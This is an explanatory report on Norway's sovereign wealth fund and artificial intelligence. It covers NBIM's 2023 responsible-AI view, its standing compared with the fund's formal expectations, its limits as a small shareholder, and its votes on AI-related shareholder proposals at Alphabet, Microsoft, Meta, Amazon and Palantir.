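# Norway's oil fund and AI: what it asks of companies and how it uses AI itself

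## The fund, its powers as a shareholder and the standing of its AI document

Norway saves the state's oil and gas revenue in the Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians call the oil fund. It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of Norway's central bank, manages it. In August 2023, NBIM published "Responsible artificial intelligence", a document on how the companies it invests in should develop and use AI. Under its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, NBIM has also made using AI compulsory for its own staff.

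The Norwegian state owns the money, the Ministry of Finance sets the mandate, and NBIM invests under it. NBIM restates this arrangement at the start of documents such as *Climate change* (2023). The aim is the highest possible return with acceptable risk, according to the 2024 annual report of Norges Bank, the central bank, as reprinted on the website Vote Earth Now. Work on governance and sustainability has to serve that aim. According to NBIM's policy on responsible investment (NBIM, 2011), last updated in February 2026, such work is meant to improve the investments' long-term performance and lower financial risk. NBIM therefore presses companies about AI mainly as an investor protecting its money.

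On 30 September 2026 the fund was worth NOK 22,014 billion (about $2.3 trillion), according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). It held shares in some 7,100 companies, and its holdings amounted to 1.5 percent of all the world's listed companies, according to trend's *Norwegens Staatsfonds mit Milliardenverlust* (2026). The government may spend up to 3 percent of the fund a year, which in 2026 comes to about NOK 600 billion, or roughly a quarter of the budget, according to Digi.no's *Tangen: Oljefondet sårbart for KI-boble* (2026).

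### What a small shareholder can do

The board and managers run a company, and an owner of one or two percent cannot give them orders. Shareholders elect the board and approve certain key decisions, normally with one vote per share, so NBIM loses whenever the other owners disagree with it. Under its policy, NBIM also will not collaborate with other investors on voting or investment decisions, so it cannot make up for its small stakes by assembling a bloc against a board.

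The fund therefore exerts most of its influence through meetings with companies and shareholder votes. NBIM's staff raise its priorities with a company's board or management and track over several years whether anything changes. NBIM votes at shareholder meetings unless a significant obstacle prevents it, and it publishes its voting instructions five days ahead where practicable, so that other investors can see how a large owner will vote. It can also file a shareholder proposal, which is a request of its own that shareholders vote on at the meeting.

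If talking to a company fails, or looks unlikely to work, NBIM can sell its shares in the company. A risk-based divestment is NBIM's own financial decision to sell because poor handling of governance or sustainability may hurt the company's value. NBIM writes in *What do we mean by expectations?* that it generally does this for "a limited number of small investments". This is because the Ministry measures the fund against an index of the world's shares and limits how far NBIM may stray from it, and NBIM counts every risk-based divestment against that limit. Selling Microsoft or Nvidia would move the fund much further from the index than selling a small mining company, which would have almost no effect.

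Ethical exclusion is a separate measure, a published ban on owning companies whose products or conduct breach ethical guidelines set by the Ministry of Finance. Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics recommended exclusions and Norges Bank decided on them. The government then suspended this system. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) announced temporary rules under which the Council only passes on the names of companies that NBIM might want to take up. Norges Bank makes no new exclusions under these rules but can still lift old ones.

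None of the criteria in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) mentions AI. An AI company could still fall under the criteria on serious or systematic human rights violations or "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". For now, the fund would respond by talking to the company, voting its shares or possibly selling them on the basis of risk.

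On 15 October 2026, a government-appointed committee proposed permanent rules to replace the temporary ones. Norges Bank would choose which measure to use, but it would generally have to try influence first, with exclusion as an option if that failed, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that a hearing would precede the government's proposal, according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). The temporary rules apply until a new framework is in place.

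### Where the AI document ranks

NBIM tells companies what it thinks in three kinds of public document. An expectation document sets out what boards should do about one sustainability topic, such as climate change or corruption. A position paper gives NBIM's stance on a corporate governance question and informs its voting guidelines. A view is a less formal article on a subject of current interest. NBIM's responsible investment report for 2024 describes these views as opinions at a point in time.

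NBIM published "Responsible artificial intelligence" as a view in August 2023. Tangen wrote it with Carine Smith Ihenacho, NBIM's chief governance and compliance officer, and the corporate governance team. NBIM also held a panel on the subject that month at Arendal Week, a yearly political festival. Tangen had called for regulation of AI earlier that year, and the document repeats the call. In it, he and Smith Ihenacho wrote that the fund would benefit, through its companies, from "comprehensive and cohesive regulation of AI", partly because clear rules on liability make markets more predictable. They added that NBIM's approach would probably evolve.

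Press coverage called the document a set of expectations. The mistake is easy to make, since the text is full of things that companies "should" do about board accountability, transparency and risk management. But NBIM filed it under "Our views", and more than three years later it had still not turned it into anything firmer. None of the eight titles in NBIM's *Expectation documents* concerns AI. Two deal with the environment (climate change and nature), and the others with tax, corruption, consumers, the workforce, human rights and the rights of children. On its page explaining what expectations are, which in September 2026 still spoke of ten topics, NBIM did not mention AI either. (The two counts probably differ because NBIM folded its older documents on water, oceans and biodiversity into the one on nature.)

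The lower rank matters most when NBIM votes. Its policy is to consider voting against a board, or filing its own proposal, where a company fails to meet NBIM's "expectations and positions". Views are absent from that sentence and from NBIM's account of its working method, in which it assesses companies against expectations and positions and then follows up with dialogue, voting and potentially divestment.

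On climate, a topic with the higher status, NBIM has six core expectations that apply to every company it owns and directly inform its votes, according to European Pensions' *Norway's NBIM publishes revised company climate expectations*. NBIM has eight core expectations for nature, ESG Today's *Norway's $2 Trillion Wealth Fund Sets Expectations for Portfolio Companies* reported. The AI view has no core list, and NBIM has not tied its votes to that view.

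NBIM can press companies on AI without an expectation document on it. The policy lets NBIM raise "a broader set of company and sector specific issues", and in the AI view it undertakes to talk to companies about responsible AI. It can also make risk-based divestments without an expectation document. Many of the harms that people fear from AI already fall under topics that have expectation documents. If a company's chatbot endangered children, for example, NBIM could hold the board to its expectations on children's rights or consumer interests without mentioning the AI view. However, a company cannot tell from the AI view when NBIM will vote against its directors.

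### What the fund has at stake in AI

The fund became one of the world's big AI investors largely without choosing to. Its benchmark weights companies mostly by market value, so a company's share of the fund grows as its price rises. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, a speech to a committee of the Storting, Norway's parliament, on 5 May 2026, Tangen (2026) said the fund had earned NOK 1,614 billion from the seven largest US technology companies over five years. That is more than two and a half times what the government is taking from the fund in 2026. At the end of 2025, the ten largest companies, seven of them US technology firms, made up 21.3 percent of the fund's shares. Tangen said the fund had never been so concentrated.

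These numbers are only a rough measure of exposure to AI. The big technology companies also sell advertising, phones and office software, so AI did not produce the whole gain. The ten largest holdings also leave out many companies whose share prices depend on hopes for AI. *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, Norges Bank's letter to the Ministry of Finance dated 1 September 2026, makes this second point about companies outside the technology sector.

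In May Tangen declined to say whether AI shares were in a bubble. In a speech at Arendal Week in August, he said the fund was "fairly likely" to disappear over time, since no country had ever held on to such a fortune. He described a scenario in which an AI bubble burst while a trade war between the United States and China escalated, and companies and households all cut debt and spending at once, as in 1929. He said the fund's shares could then lose at least 80 percent of their value, according to IPE (2026). Shares were 72 percent of the fund, so the loss would be nearly 60 percent of the whole. Tangen called this a simplified picture and thought a new depression less likely than in 1929, because central banks now have better tools. He told the news agency NTB that different things used to go wrong at different companies, but now a single thing could bring down much of the portfolio, as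 Digi.no reported.

Norges Bank was more careful in its September letter, writing that many of the largest companies in the index depend on the same few factors: the return on AI infrastructure, US technology regulation and access to advanced chips. Its staff had modelled what would happen if AI disappointed investors. The fund lost 18 percent of its value in the 2024 exercise and 35 percent in the 2025 exercise, which used different assumptions and an even more concentrated market. Tangen's figure is much worse because he was describing a general financial collapse, with AI as one of its triggers.

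Even so, the bank advised against capping the fund's holdings in any market, sector or company. A cap can shut an investor out of the companies with the best prospects, and in the bank's calculations back to 1994, tighter caps on single companies consistently gave lower returns. Caps would also be poorly suited to this risk, because a limit on the technology sector would miss AI exposure elsewhere, and a limit on a single company could stop binding if the company split in two, even though the fund would own just as much of the same business. The bank found only modest differences overall between what investors earned after periods of high and low concentration, although about a decade of weak returns followed each of the peaks in US market concentration in the late 1960s and around 2000. It concluded that the fund must accept the risk as a feature of a market-weighted index.

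Part of that risk soon materialized. The fund's third-quarter loss was small, at 0.5 percent, and NBIM's deputy chief executive Trond Grande attributed it mainly to rising interest rates. Then US shares dropped. By 6 November the fund had lost more than $160 billion, or 8 percent of its value, in a little over four months, mainly because of American companies, according to Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026). An 8 percent loss from the mid-year value of NOK 22.7 trillion would leave roughly NOK 21 trillion, about what the fund was worth at the end of 2025.

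This exposure arguably gives NBIM a reason to press the AI companies hard. It cannot realistically sell them, so if one of them is badly run, the fund shares the loss. It also owns pieces of some 7,000 other businesses, so it loses money when an AI developer damages them or the economy they depend on. An investor with a single technology stock might welcome the company pushing such costs onto others, but NBIM has much less to gain from that.

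The same numbers also give Norway a reason to be lenient with the technology giants. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg connected the suspension of the ethics rules to the fund's sale of its shares in Caterpillar, the machinery maker whose bulldozers Israel used in Gaza. He feared that the case would set a precedent and force the fund to sell technology holdings worth as much as $230 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025). The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules* (2025) reported his argument that losing even one of the US giants would harm the fund's standing as a broad index fund. The review committee now wants Norges Bank to consider, before excluding any company, whether the fund can stay broad and diversified. Schjerva's opinion piece *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* (2026) objects that this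 makes the technology giants "too big to exclude", because the larger a company grows, the safer it is from the fund's strongest sanction.

Schjerva's objection is sound when it comes to selling. NBIM probably has less influence in meetings too, since a company that knows the fund must keep its shares has less to fear from annoying it. But politicians suspended the exclusions because they worried about having to sell, and NBIM can oppose a director at Alphabet or Meta, or support a shareholder proposal on AI, without selling any shares.

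## What the document asks of a company, and how to judge whether it complies

To oppose a director over AI, NBIM would have to say what the company had done wrong. Its fullest account of what it wants from companies is its AI view, which Tangen and Smith Ihenacho arranged under three headings: board accountability, transparency and explainability, and robust risk management. According to Nevalainen's *Responsible AI*, the International Corporate Governance Network, an investor body, lists all three in its own guide and adds responsible AI practices and regulatory compliance.

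A section of NBIM's *Consumer interests* makes many of the same requests, and they rank higher there because it is an expectation document. A bank, hospital group or social media company therefore has more reason to take those requests seriously than a mining company does.

### Regulation, and who has to do how much

The AI view opens by calling for regulation, which NBIM hopes will bring clear safety standards. On global enforcement, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho wrote that many experts and companies see an international oversight body as a suitable solution, but they did not call for one themselves. Tangen conceded that global rules would be "very hard" to achieve, according to The Next Web's *Norwegian wealth fund warns of AI risks while reeling in billions* (2023).

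NBIM asks companies, and AI developers above all, to deal "constructively and transparently" with regulators. A company could show this by publishing its positions on AI bills and its replies to consultations. A developer that openly lobbies to defeat a safety bill is being transparent, but NBIM does not explain whether this counts as constructive.

In the meantime, NBIM wants companies to govern themselves. Cole (2024) observed in *AI Regulation and Governance* that there was still little binding law on AI a year later. In July 2023, American AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. According to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms*, Smith Ihenacho called these "a good start" and saw room for investors to "fill the gap" left by missing regulation.

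How much a company has to do depends on two rules. The first is proportionality, which means that a company whose AI can do more damage should do more about it. A salmon farmer that uses a chatbot to draft emails needs to do very little. But Tangen and Smith Ihenacho measure proportion in two ways. They want governance and due diligence to match the AI's potential impacts, and board expertise and risk management to match the company's own risk exposure. The two measures can give different results. A video app that keeps teenagers awake at night may face hardly any legal or financial risk for it, so a token effort would be proportionate to the company's risk even though it would be negligent given the harm to teenagers.

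The second rule is that companies that develop or own AI systems have "a particular responsibility". Smith Ihenacho told Reuters that the big technology companies have to take responsibility because they are driving the change. But apart from the emphasis on dealing with regulators, the AI view places no duty on developers alone. They are supposed to do the same things as other companies more thoroughly, and NBIM does not say how much more. It is also unclear who counts as a developer. A hospital group that buys a model and retrains it on its own patient records is arguably both developer and user.

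### Board accountability

NBIM holds the board accountable for how a company develops and uses AI. It expects directors to weigh the competitive benefits of new technology against the risks, including risks to people outside the company. They should have enough expertise and resources to do this, oversee the company's AI policies and make sure staff follow them. The policies should fit the company's actual uses of AI, and the company should update them regularly.

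As evidence, a company could publish its AI policy with the date the board approved it, the charter of the committee that handles AI, and a description of what the directors know about AI. Smith Ihenacho offered a simple oral test in an interview in Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says* (2024). A board should be able to say what the company's AI policy is, whether its use of AI is high or low risk, where customers encounter AI, and whether the company is open about it.

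She added that a board does not need a designated AI expert, as long as the directors understand the subject as a group. Tangen had sounded stricter a year earlier, when The Next Web reported him as saying that the fund would vote against companies that lacked AI expertise on their boards. NBIM's *Global voting guidelines* include a rule on general industry expertise. In developed markets, NBIM opposes re-electing the chair of the nomination committee unless at least one non-executive director has worked in the industry. The guidelines contain no such rule for AI expertise, so a company has to guess how much knowledge is enough.

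NBIM also wants AI policies to follow international standards. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should look for harm they may do to people, prevent it, and put right any harm they have caused. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. They cover fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. It covers similar ground and is addressed mainly to governments.

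A company's claim to be aligned with these standards is hard to check because none of them comes with an official certificate. A company can endorse the OECD's principles in one sentence and change nothing. Storebrand, a Norwegian financial group, described a review in which 71 companies had ethical AI principles but only 29 disclosed how they put them into practice. Only 16 had carried out a human rights impact assessment in 2024. An impact assessment is much better evidence than a policy, since the company has to name the people its AI might hurt and explain what it did to address the risk.

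### Transparency and explainability

This heading covers both explainability and transparency, which *Norges Bank Articulates Responsible AI Expectations* (Morrison, 2023) distinguishes. Explainability concerns how a system works and how its makers built it, while transparency concerns whether people know that the company is using AI at all.

On explainability, a company should be able to describe the design, training and testing of any AI system it develops or uses, and how the system fits with human values and intent. It should let stakeholders judge how accurate and reliable the system is, and give trusted outsiders, such as auditors and regulators, enough information to verify it. AI developers can point to the reports many of them publish with a new model, which describe its training and test results. Other companies could show test results and the terms on which an auditor can inspect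 the system.

NBIM's standard is difficult to apply because it includes systems that a company merely uses. Many companies now rely on large language models from developers that keep much of their training secret. These companies can explain how they tested a model on their own work, but they can't find out exactly what the developer trained it on. Nearly all of them would fail the standard if it were read literally. NBIM presumably did not mean this, and proportionality allows a more lenient reading, but NBIM has not said how much a buyer must know. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho acknowledge that AI gets harder to explain as models become more complex, but they do not say whether a company should give up a model that it cannot explain.

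The requests about transparency are easier to check. People should know when they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content, and how a company has used AI in a decision about them. If the outcome harms them, they should have access to remedy, meaning a way to complain and have the harm put right. As evidence, a company could show its labels, its letters to customers, and figures on how many complaints it received and how often it changed a decision.

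NBIM's other documents are firmer on remedy than the AI view. *Consumer interests* calls for complaint channels that are "easily accessible and effective". *Sustainability due diligence* says companies should also provide or cooperate in remediation where required. Neither says whether a person wronged by an AI system should get an apology, a new decision or money.

### Risk management

NBIM wants companies to look for the risks of AI before something goes wrong, including where a system stops being reliable and what would happen if it failed. It also wants them to protect privacy and security, prevent discrimination, guard against misinformation and deception, and keep humans in effective control. Good evidence that a company complies would include a list of its AI systems ranked by risk, test reports that include the failures, a plan for switching a system off, and a record of who can overrule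 it.

NBIM says that systems that could pose "particularly severe risks" should have additional controls, but it does not say which systems these are or what the controls should be. This is probably the most important gap in the AI view for the largest AI developers, whose systems could do the most harm. They can decide for themselves when the extra controls begin, so a developer that judged its newest model safe enough would comply without adding any.

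NBIM also asks companies to take particular care with people in vulnerable situations, such as children. It recommends diverse teams and datasets, and consulting the people a system may affect. Some failures are obvious, such as running a chatbot that is popular with teenagers without ever studying its effects on them. Companies are also responsible for harms they cause or contribute to along the value chain. NBIM also leaves open whether a developer contributes to harm when a customer misuses its model.

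The easiest request to check is that AI systems, guidelines and risk processes should undergo independent verification and regular audits, because an outsider either has or hasn't examined the system. But this request appears only in the AI view, and not in *Consumer interests* or in the summary of the AI view in NBIM's report on responsible investment in 2023 (NBIM, 2024). NBIM also didn't specify how often audits should happen, who counts as independent, or what standard the auditor should apply.

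### An illustration: the refused loan

Smith Ihenacho illustrated the purpose of explainability by telling Reuters that people should be able to go back to a company and ask how its algorithm works, and "Why did I not get the loan?" Suppose a bank uses an outside supplier's model to decide on personal loans, and the model turns an applicant down. Proportionality would excuse the bank from little of what NBIM asks, because the decision matters a good deal to the applicant and NBIM named finance as one of its priority sectors for AI. The table applies some of what NBIM asks to the bank.

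| Ask | Pass | Fail | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | The board approved the policy on credit models and reviews it every year | Managers adopted the policy without the board | The board reviews the policy, but no director could question the supplier's engineers |
| Explaining the system | The bank can describe the model's training data and test results | Nobody at the bank can describe either | The supplier shares the test results but keeps the training data secret |
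| Telling applicants | The refusal letter mentions the model | Applicants never learn that a model was involved | Only the small print mentions the model |
| Remedy | An employee with the power to reverse refusals handles complaints | Applicants have nowhere to complain | The employee has that power but hardly ever uses it |
| Audit | An outside firm examines the model every year | Nobody has examined the model since its launch | The bank's internal auditors examine it every three years |

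In every row, the bank fails because something is missing. The AI view is reasonably useful for checking whether a company has a policy, a notice, a complaint route and an audit, but much less useful for judging whether any of them is good enough.

Suppose the letter explains that the bank's model compares an applicant's income, debts and payment history with those of earlier borrowers. The bank has then told the applicant how it used AI in the decision, as the AI view requires, but the applicant still does not know whether the problem was the income, the debts or a missed payment in 2021. The bank arguably meets the written standard but fails the one Smith Ihenacho gave when speaking.

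The answer also depends on the kind of model. An employee can read the reason off a simple scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for debt. If the model is a neural network that combines hundreds of variables, the bank can often only estimate which ones mattered most, and different methods can give different results.

Discrimination is even harder to judge. *Consumer interests* warns financial companies about discriminatory access to services and tells companies to address "harmful biases" in AI systems, but NBIM does not say whether fairness means equal accuracy or equal approval rates. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two districts, and 900 applicants in the first and 700 in the second would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, so the bank could pass on accuracy but fail on approval rates, which would be 90 percent in the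 first district and 70 percent in the second. To equalise the rates, the bank could refuse 200 people in the first district who would have repaid, or lend to 200 in the second who would not repay.

Human oversight raises a similar problem. If a loan officer signs off on 200 of a model's refusals a day and has never reversed one, the model may be excellent or the officer may not be reading the files. NBIM asks for "effective" oversight but doesn't explain how to tell which is true.

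### Is the document too general?

The AI view contains no thresholds, metrics or deadlines. In *Consumer interests*, NBIM suggests figures that companies might report on data, privacy and AI, such as data breaches, privacy complaints and the number of verified human users. None of these would measure whether an AI system is accurate or fair. NBIM later held planned talks with selected companies about AI, aiming to understand their governance and encourage due diligence "as appropriate", according to its *Thematic dialogues in 2024*. NBIM also scores companies on how well they report on topics such as climate and human rights, but its responsible investment report for 2025 mentions no score for AI.

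The document's lack of technical thresholds can reasonably be defended. One text has to serve thousands of companies, and no single accuracy threshold would make sense for both cancer screening and film recommendations. NBIM holds small stakes in companies and says it does not "micromanage" boards. It votes against shareholder proposals that it finds overly prescriptive, so issuing prescriptive demands of its own would be odd. Any technical thresholds set in August 2023 would probably be out of date by now.

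But NBIM sets numerical rules for the same companies on other subjects. Under its voting guidelines, it opposes directors who attend fewer than 75 percent of board meetings, and in developed markets those who sit on more than five boards. Some requirements vary by type of company. Large and medium-sized companies in developed markets need boards that are at least half independent, or a third if one shareholder has majority control, while companies in emerging markets need only two independent members. On climate, NBIM expects every company in the portfolio to have set a net zero target by 2040.

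Board attendance is much easier to count than the quality of AI oversight, so the defence justifies leaving out thresholds for how well AI systems should perform. It does not explain why NBIM has no minimum list of disclosures, at least for the large AI developers that it already singles out. NBIM could ask each of them for a board-approved AI policy, the name of the responsible committee, its definition of a severe risk and the date of its last outside audit. The assessment that Storebrand described shows that outsiders can count such things. Asking for them would also fit NBIM's voting rules, under which it supports shareholder proposals for "reasonable disclosure" of how a company governs its material sustainability risks.

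## How the fund follows up: meetings, votes, sales and exclusions

NBIM began in 2023 by sending its AI view to the boards of 60 of the fund's largest holdings, with a focus on health care. In August 2024 Smith Ihenacho thought boards still needed to build competence in AI. That year NBIM also ran a thematic dialogue (a planned series of meetings with tracked objectives) on responsible AI with 15 technology and consumer companies. These are a tiny share of the 7,100 companies in the portfolio, but the fund's money is so concentrated that a few well-chosen companies can cover much of its exposure to AI.

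The talks after that are harder to follow. In 2025 NBIM held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies and discussed governance or sustainability in 1,498 of them, according to its *Responsible investment 2025*. Capital management came up in 863 meetings, climate change in 422, consumer interests in 97 and data privacy in 16. The report's table of meeting topics has no line for AI, and NBIM does not name a dialogue on AI in the report.

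The work may still have continued. NBIM put 319 meetings under "other governance topics" and 150 under "other social topics", and either group could include talks about AI. AI probably also came up in some of its 193 meetings with board members, where it likes to discuss strategy and major risks. But outsiders can't tell how many of these conversations were about a company's AI safeguards and how many were about what it will earn from AI.

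NBIM could easily check whether it kept raising responsible AI with companies after 2024 by searching its meeting notes, as it has already done for climate. It used AI to go through the notes from 32,000 company meetings and found that the share touching on climate rose from 7 percent in 2015 to almost 30 percent in 2024.

### How NBIM decides on shareholder proposals

Votes are much better documented, because NBIM publishes each one and gives a reason when it opposes the board or rejects a shareholder proposal. It supports the board by default, and in 2025 it followed the board's recommendation on 94 percent of all resolutions.

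NBIM judges shareholder proposals case by case and has three standard grounds for rejecting one: the subject is not material for the company's sector, the company has no significant gaps in how it manages or reports the risk, or the proposal is too prescriptive, meaning it dictates strategy, methods or deadlines. NBIM used the last ground at Amazon in 2026 against a proposal on the financial impact of the company's renewable energy and climate commitments. It reasons that a shareholder with one or two percent of a company knows less about the business than the board does and should ask for information before asking for particular actions.

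Shareholders put 316 sustainability proposals to a vote in 2025, down from 472 the year before. NBIM also supported fewer of them because, it said, their quality had declined.

NBIM says it assesses companies against its "public expectations on environmental and social issues", but it has no expectation document on AI. When it finds no significant gap in a company's handling of AI, it could be measuring against the AI section of *Consumer interests*, the AI view, or what other companies do. NBIM doesn't specify which in its published reasons.

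### The Alphabet vote of June 2026

NBIM's best-known vote on AI took place at Alphabet, Google's parent company, on 5 June 2026. The investment firm Zevin had filed Proposal 11, which asked for a report on gaps in how Alphabet governs the data of its users and cloud customers. According to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), the investors wanted to know whether these gaps could let governments use Google's products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. They also wanted Alphabet to recommend ways to reduce the risk.

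Their main example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. They also worried that Google had dropped a pledge to stay out of weapons and certain kinds of surveillance when it rewrote its AI principles in 2025. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Nolan that investors wanted to know whether Google can see what a government does with its tools and whether it would intervene if it found misuse.

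More than 40 investors, together managing $1.15 trillion, backed the proposal, but their Alphabet shares were worth about $2.2 billion, or 0.05 percent of the company. The fund owns 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies on average, so its Alphabet stake was probably many times larger, and NBIM's support gave the campaign more weight.

Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals on the ballot. It responded to Proposal 11 by saying that it already had a multi-layered privacy framework and disclosed a great deal, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). NBIM voted for the proposal, explaining that it will consider supporting a call for reasonable disclosure where a company's own disclosure "does not meet our needs as a financial investor". This is a standard explanation, which NBIM also used word for word for a proposal about antisemitism on Meta's platforms. It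 does not mention AI, Israel or surveillance, so Alphabet could not learn from it which disclosures NBIM found missing.

The proposal got 6.01 percent of the vote. It could not have passed without insiders' support, because Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each and give insiders 58.9 percent of the voting power. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7 percent. Even without the Class B shares, support would have been an estimated 18.5 percent. This is the highest the figure could be, because the estimate assumes that every Class B share voted with the board.

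Proposal 12 at the same meeting dealt much more directly with AI oversight than this vote, which press coverage presented as being about that subject. It was a request for Alphabet to add oversight of AI risk to the charter of the board's audit committee. NBIM voted against it and found no significant gaps. The board had argued that it had enough technical expertise and had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. That committee met once that year.

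NBIM found Alphabet's management or reporting of the risk good enough, based on arrangements that included a committee that had met only once. It did not argue that telling boards which committee should do the work would be too prescriptive, though a shareholder who wants boards to be accountable for AI can reasonably leave that decision to them.

NBIM did support Proposal 13, which asked for an outside assessment of how Alphabet limits AI-generated misinformation. This fits well with NBIM's AI view, in which it asks companies to guard against misinformation and let independent parties check their systems. The proposal received 9.26 percent of the vote.

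### Votes on AI at other companies

Before it opposed Alphabet's management over AI, NBIM had done the same at Microsoft, where it voted in December 2024 for a report on AI-generated misinformation. The table shows how NBIM voted on proposals directly about AI at four large developers. It leaves out proposals on the energy and water that data centres use, and broader ones on privacy and human rights, such as Alphabet's Proposal 11.

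| Meeting | NBIM backed | NBIM opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Reports on the sourcing of AI data and on AI in oil and gas production |
| Amazon, 2025 | None | Outside assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks; report on the use of external data for AI |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | None | Reports on customers' misuse of AI and cloud services, AI data, censorship by generative AI, and AI in oil and gas production |
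| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | Report on the use of external data for AI |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter; report on the use of external data for AI |

NBIM backed three of these 14 proposals. Of the other eleven, it considered the 2024 proposal on oil and gas immaterial and found no significant gaps in the remaining ten cases. It called none of the eleven too prescriptive, although that is one of the two main reasons it gives for rejecting sustainability proposals.

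NBIM voted most consistently on data. All five meetings included a proposal on where the company gets the data for its AI or how it oversees that data, and NBIM opposed every one. At Alphabet this was the most popular of the AI proposals, with 12.21 percent of the vote and up to 37.6 percent among outside shareholders. NBIM's opposition is surprising because in the AI view it asks companies to be able to describe how they trained their systems, and the big developers keep much of that secret. But the proposals were mainly about a narrower issue, improper use of other people's data, so NBIM may have thought that existing reports on privacy and data governance covered it.

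NBIM supported a shareholder proposal at Meta about the company's use of people's conversations with its chatbots. Under the proposal, the board would have overseen a data protection assessment of how Meta uses these conversations to personalise advertising and content, including how users can opt out, according to PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment*, an entry in an investor network's database. The proposal failed, according to Webull's *Meta Shareholders Reject Proposal On Dual Class Capital Structure* (2026). NBIM backed five of the ten shareholder proposals at that meeting, an unusually high number according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment*.

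The fund's votes on customers who misuse AI are the hardest to reconcile. In December 2025 shareholders asked Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks prevent, identify and address misuse of its AI and cloud services, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. The request followed reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's products for mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The fund held about $50 billion of Microsoft shares, and NBIM sided with the company, as Skjeseth (2025) reported in *Norway: Sovereign wealth fund backs Microsoft over Israel human rights concerns*. Six months later, NBIM supported a proposal about much the same concern, this time involving Google's cloud and the Israeli government.

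NBIM says that it may vote differently in similar cases because companies' practices and risks differ. Microsoft had by then investigated and disabled some of the software that the Israeli military used, which might explain the vote. However, Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement for the proposal's supporters, says that Microsoft's first review missed the misuse and that the company started the second only after journalists had found it. The source is partisan, but if it is right, Microsoft's checks had exactly the kind of failure that the proposal was about.

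At the same Microsoft meeting, NBIM supported a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems. The proposal asked Microsoft to consider whether states could use its technology for surveillance or repression, according to GeekWire. NBIM therefore saw a gap in Microsoft's disclosure about where it does business, but not in how it checks on its customers. Both proposals won more than a quarter of the vote. Microsoft's shareholders will vote on a new version of the customer misuse proposal on 8 December 2026.

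NBIM was less hesitant at Palantir, a data analysis company, where it voted for all three shareholder proposals in 2026. These included proposals for an outside assessment of the company's human rights due diligence and for a human rights impact assessment. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026) linked the votes to pressure from the Norwegian public. Investor Advocates for Social Justice quotes a co-filer who put support for the impact assessment at 56 percent among investors outside the company.

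### Votes against directors

A shareholder proposal is usually only a request, so a board can ignore it even if it passes. A vote against a director is more personal. In 2025 NBIM voted against at least one director at each of 35 companies with heightened sustainability risk, in 28 cases over environmental failures and in seven over social ones.

At the big AI companies, NBIM has opposed directors only for other reasons. It voted against Satya Nadella at Microsoft in 2024 and 2025 because he is both chair and chief executive. At Meta in 2026, it withheld its vote from John Elkann because it thought he had too many other commitments. Its record shows that it supported every director at Alphabet and Palantir in 2026 and at Amazon in 2025, including at meetings where it thought the company disclosed too little. Despite Tangen's warning in 2023, NBIM did not cite a lack of AI expertise at any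 of these meetings.

NBIM's most useful vote on AI may be its support for giving every share one vote at Alphabet and Meta, although that proposal does not mention AI. It got 31.1 percent of the vote at Alphabet, but up to 95.9 percent among outside shareholders. If it passed, the founders could no longer outvote everyone else on AI, but most of the AI proposals of 2026 would have failed even with equal voting rights.

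### Sales and exclusions

NBIM made 58 risk-based divestments in 2025, a figure that includes companies it decided not to buy. NBIM's *Responsible investment 2024* reports 49 for 2024. Of the 58, NBIM listed 19 under human rights, five under consumer interests and none under AI. The 15 listed under "other" could include a sale over AI, but NBIM has not identified one.

We would also learn little from such a sale about the companies that matter most, because NBIM mostly uses this tool on small investments. One of its examples for 2025 was a small producer of agricultural commodities that showed signs of fraud.

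Exclusion on ethical grounds used to be the more serious threat, because the Council on Ethics could recommend it for a company of any size. Norges Bank announced ten exclusions in 2025 before the government suspended the system.

Two of the review committee's proposals from October 2026 would make exclusion unlikely for technology companies even if the government restored it. Under the first, selling a generic product would normally not be a reason to exclude a company, even if a customer used the product to commit grave abuses, according to Schjerva. Cloud storage and general-purpose AI models presumably count as generic, since the same service can handle hospital records or support a surveillance programme. The rule would then protect companies from exclusion in the sort of case that shareholders raised at Microsoft and Alphabet.

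The second proposal is that Norges Bank should consider how a company's home country might react. The committee pointed to the American response when the fund excluded Caterpillar. Schjerva objects that a government could then protect its companies just by making a credible threat, which would favour firms from powerful countries. The committee's concern is also reasonable, because losing access to the American market would hurt the fund far more than any single exclusion would help anyone. But most of the large AI developers are American, so this consideration would favour them nearly every time.

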